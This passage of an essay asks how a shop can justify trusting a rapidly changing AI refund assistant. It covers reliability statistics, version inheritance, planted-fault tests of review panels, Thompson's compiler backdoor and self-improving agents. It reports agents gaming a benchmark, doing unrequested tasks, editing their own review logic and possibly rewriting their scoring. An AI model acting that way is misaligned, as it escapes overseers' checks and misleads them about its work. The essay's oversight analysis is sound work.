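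The work may also change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used, so the same operating system can fail far more often at one site than at another. A six-month record on postage refunds is weak evidence of how a system will handle warranty claims, which involve larger sums, photographs of damage and people with more reason to lie.

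Whether people notice harm depends on what they check. In early tests of Ouroboros, the agent had access to the operator's home folder, so its retries could leave files on his real desktop. In other early tests, the program kept using an old network address after a virtual machine restarted, so parallel tests could act on the wrong machine. The developers found both faults by examining the run records. A success rate alone would probably not have revealed the stray files.

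Better performance can also come with less respect for limits. The audit on Terminal-Bench found an attempt that earned full marks without doing the task as intended. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on praise, some agents got better at requested tasks but also became much more likely to carry out tasks nobody had requested.

The argument is sound with a narrower conclusion, that the shop may have good grounds to trust this version of the assistant with postage refunds of up to $1,000 a day until something relevant changes. The shop needs new evidence to support the wider conclusion, and how much it needs depends on how often the assistant changes.

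### How quickly the evidence expires

Suppose the manager wants to be 95% confident that the assistant mishandles fewer than one claim in 1,000. As with the 500 test orders, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean trials is roughly $3/n$, so she needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Even a version that mishandles one claim in 2,000, half the rate she allows, would pass this test only about 22% of the time.

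For ordinary software, the shop pays this large expense once per release. Hope made 1,085 commits in 161 days, or 6.7 a day. If the assistant changed as often and the shop tested every version afresh, the shop would need to run about 20,000 trials a day. At an assumed ten cents each, the trials would cost $2,000 a day, roughly three times what Hope's models cost for all its work.

Daily use cannot supply the trials instead. Hope handled about 205 public messages per commit. Even if someone had checked all 205 and found no mistakes, this would show only that the version then running failed less than about 1.5% of the time, and by then the next version would have replaced it.

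A long history of repairs is not sufficient grounds to trust a system. Littlewood and Strigini describe data from testing a command and control system, where programmers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The common faults appear early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

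Most methods for predicting such growth also assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini reject that assumption for critical software, because a bad repair can do unlimited harm. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Hope's register averages 16 recurrences for each kind of error, but that figure doesn't separate recurrences before a repair from those after it, so it cannot be used to tell how many repairs worked.

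### Whether a small change can inherit the old evidence

Most changes are small, and it seems wasteful to discard 3,000 trials because the assistant has learned that one tracking page is slow. Regulators accept a similar argument. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before, and the FDA's simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

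They ask how much a new version may borrow from the old one's record. Let $p$ be the old version's failure rate, which they first assume is known, and let $c$ be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. Before anyone tests the new version, its expected failure rate could be as high as

$$1 - (1-p)\,c$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $c = 99\%$, this is about 1.1%, or eleven times the old rate. The increase comes from the 1% chance that the change made things worse, since nothing so far rules out a version that fails every time.

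A short test rules out such gross failures. Littlewood and colleagues review a method by which 30 trials without a failure lower the worst-case expected failure rate to about 0.11%, close to the old rate. At 6.7 changes a day, this requires 200 trials a day instead of 20,000. An expected rate is a weaker assurance than a limit that holds with 95% confidence, but it would be enough for many changes to a refund assistant.

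Inheritance is therefore a good reply if the shop has measured the old version's failure rate, as the calculation assumes. That requires a version that stayed the same long enough to be measured, and an assistant that has changed daily since its launch may never have had one.

The shop also needs a reason for the 99% figure. It has one for a repaired routine that can return only a date or "unknown", because such a routine can do little damage. For a new general instruction, which may affect every conversation, the same figure would be a guess. A change with a short text can still be a large change, as in the experiments where good advice about fixing bugs made an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests.

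Even well-founded confidence wears away. If each change has an independent 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none of 100 changes has made the assistant worse is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

At Hope's pace, 100 changes take 15 days. To keep the overall chance at 95% across them, the shop would need to be 99.95% sure of each change. The shop can therefore rely on inherited evidence for a few changes between thorough tests, but not as a replacement for those tests.

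Even an assessor who is certain that a new version is better can overestimate its reliability. Suppose an old program was either perfect or failed once in 100 uses, with equal chances. Its replacement is perfect if the old program was, and otherwise fails once in 1,000 uses. The replacement then passes 1,000 trials without a failure. An assessor who reused the old program's odds would expect less than one failure in two million uses, because a program that failed once in 100 would almost certainly have failed by now. The correct figure is about one in 3,700. Any fault left in the replacement causes failures less often, so a run without failures is weaker evidence that the fault is absent. Littlewood and colleagues prove that reusing the old record as it stands gives optimistic predictions.

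### Whether trust can attach to the review process

The shop might instead trust the review process that every change passes through, which would avoid the daily trials. That process may stay the same while the assistant changes. People similarly rely on a pharmacy's checking procedure without testing each bottle.

Hope's block rate looks like evidence for such a process, since the panel has recently stopped 63.5% of proposed edits. But a block rate doesn't reveal how many faulty edits got through. Two imaginary panels that each review 1,000 edits can have exactly the same rate:

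| | Careful panel | Panel that blocks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty edits proposed | 640 | 400 |
| Faulty edits blocked | 630 | 254 |
| Sound edits blocked | 5 | 381 |
| Block rate | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Edits accepted | 365 | 365 |
| Faulty edits among those accepted | 10 (3%) | 146 (40%) |

Hope's other figures add to the doubt. If each of the 1,085 commits came from one of the 1,522 reviewed attempts, at most 29% of attempts failed over the whole period, less than half the recent rate. The panel may have become stricter, the agent's proposals may have become worse, or the figures may count different things.

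The shop can plant faults to measure how often a panel misses harmful edits. An engineer writes edits she knows to be harmful, mixes them with ordinary ones, and counts how many the panel stops. The operator of the healthcare software did something similar when she had her project recreate failures to see whether the tests detected them. To be 95% confident that the panel misses fewer than 1% of harmful edits, the shop would need it to catch all of 299 planted edits. This is a demanding test, but the shop would repeat it only when the review process changes, not every time the assistant does.

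If the panel passed, the result would be valuable. Suppose the assistant proposes about nine edits a day, as Hope does, and 5% of them are harmful. A panel that misses 1% of the harmful edits would approve one about every seven months.

However, the result depends on how closely the planted faults resemble the assistant's own. If the engineer plants crude errors and the assistant makes subtle ones, the measured miss rate will be too low. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, a paper on research priorities, Littlewood and Strigini called for more rigour in using evidence about a process to judge the software it produces.

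Using several reviewers also helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful edits would together miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same ones. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent. Adding a hurried person may not help much either, given how many dangerous commands people approved in Anthropic's experiment.

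The review process also has to stay the same, because a measured miss rate no longer applies once the reviewers or their instructions change, just as a test of the assistant no longer applies once the assistant changes. Ouroboros is weak here because its review logic is in the repository that the agent edits. The protected files and the fingerprint make careless changes harder. But in the most permissive mode the agent may edit protected files if the panel agrees, so a panel that misses some kinds of problem could approve a change that makes it miss more. The launcher, which the agent does not edit, can stop the agent but does not review its edits.

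### Thompson's compiler and the regress of checkers

Somebody could check the panel with another model, but then that model would need checking too. The classic account of this regress is Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the lecture whose hidden compiler fault came up earlier. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how to build the fault:

1. He altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, the result would accept a password he knew as well as the right one. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
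2. He added a second alteration that recognised the source code of the compiler itself and inserted both alterations into the compiled result.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it, and removed both alterations from the source code.

From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source code got an altered compiler, and that compiler produced an altered login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect someone who uses untrusted code. He could have used an assembler, a loader or the instructions built into the processor instead of the compiler, and the lower the level, the harder the fault is to find.

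Ouroboros keeps a full history of its code, and the fingerprint ensures that the program commits exactly the text the panel reviewed. But neither covers the model weights that produce the agent's and the panel's judgements. If both models tend to believe any note that mentions a manager's permission, the agent may write a skill that acts on such notes, and the panel may find nothing wrong with it. The repository would contain no record of this tendency. Unlike Thompson's fault, which needed a clever attacker, this one could arise by accident.

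Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. That helps little when an agent wrote 94.2% of the commits. *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004) draws a more useful lesson from the lecture, which is to treat important systems as untrustworthy and guard them with independent limits on what they can do. Examples of such limits are an effect ceiling and Hope's external spending limit and emergency stop.

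Thompson's argument applies equally to the limits. The shop's payment tool may have only thirty lines, but they too pass through a compiler that nobody at the shop wrote, and logic alone cannot end the regress. In practice the shop can still stop checking at the payment tool, because an old compiler fault is unlikely to loosen the limits on this assistant's refunds, and the assistant cannot alter the compiler to create such a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which keeps the danger of trusting small, from well-grounded trust, which removes it. The shop can hope for justified trust only about its total losses, because the limit doesn't check whether each refund is right.

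### When improvement outpaces oversight

Research on self-improvement also faces a regress. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the part that decides what the agent should change about itself, and that part stayed fixed. A second program could improve it, but the second program would then be the fixed part. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, published in March 2026 and revised in November) avoids this by combining the agent that does the work and the agent that makes the changes into one program, which can edit all of itself.

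The method raised the score for predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers from 0 to 0.71 on papers the system had not seen. The score began at zero partly because the first version gave its answers in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues also took the part that makes the changes, after it had been improved in runs on paper review and robotics, and used it to improve an agent that grades solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The grading score rose by 0.63 within 50 rounds, while the original version of that part achieved no gain in the same number of rounds.

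So the system had learned something general about how to improve agents. Zhang and colleagues add that they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

Their answer to the regress works for the part of the system that makes changes, but they did not extend it to the part that judges those changes. In the main experiments, the agents could not alter how the system scored them or chose which of them to develop further. This restriction mattered when one version came to predict acceptance for 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The agent noticed the imbalance and corrected it, which raised accuracy to 63%. If it had been able to rewrite its own scoring, it might have removed the bad score instead.

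A smaller experiment tested whether a fixed rule for choosing which agents to develop holds the system back. The average score was 0.532 with a fixed rule that people had designed, 0.491 when the agents could rewrite the rule, starting from random choice, and 0.428 with random choice throughout. The differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that people had to give up control of this rule to get good results.

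Zhang and colleagues nevertheless warn that self-improving systems could change far faster than people can audit or understand them, and that safeguards such as sandboxes and controlled tests may become strained or even infeasible. They also expect agents to find weaknesses in whatever scores them. They recommend human oversight and varied tests that people renew periodically. Both take people's time, and people have less time to do this work when a system changes quickly.

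They describe the central problem as a balance between the benefits of AI and the trust that people are willing to place in it. But people's willingness to trust a system is weak evidence that they have grounds to. The shop's employees were willing to stop reading the assistant's notes, though nothing about the assistant had given them grounds to do so.

Hope gives a rough idea of how close such systems are to outpacing human review. One careful reviewer could keep up with its 6.7 daily commits, which at half an hour each would take her less than three and a half hours a day. She could not keep up with the whole system, because reading its 175,755 lines of code at an assumed 400 lines an hour would take about eleven working weeks, during which the agent would make some 500 further commits. If the agent worked ten times as fast, the commits alone would need more than four full-time reviewers.

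The shop controls how fast changes go live, which is separate from how fast the system improves. The assistant could propose changes all week, and the shop could release them together each Monday as one new version. The 3,000 trials would then be spread over the week, at about 430 a day. If the new version failed, an engineer would have to work out which of nearly fifty changes caused the failure. A customer whose tracking page was broken on Tuesday would also have to wait until the next Monday for a fix. For warranty claims at $500 each, the manager may well prefer to wait.
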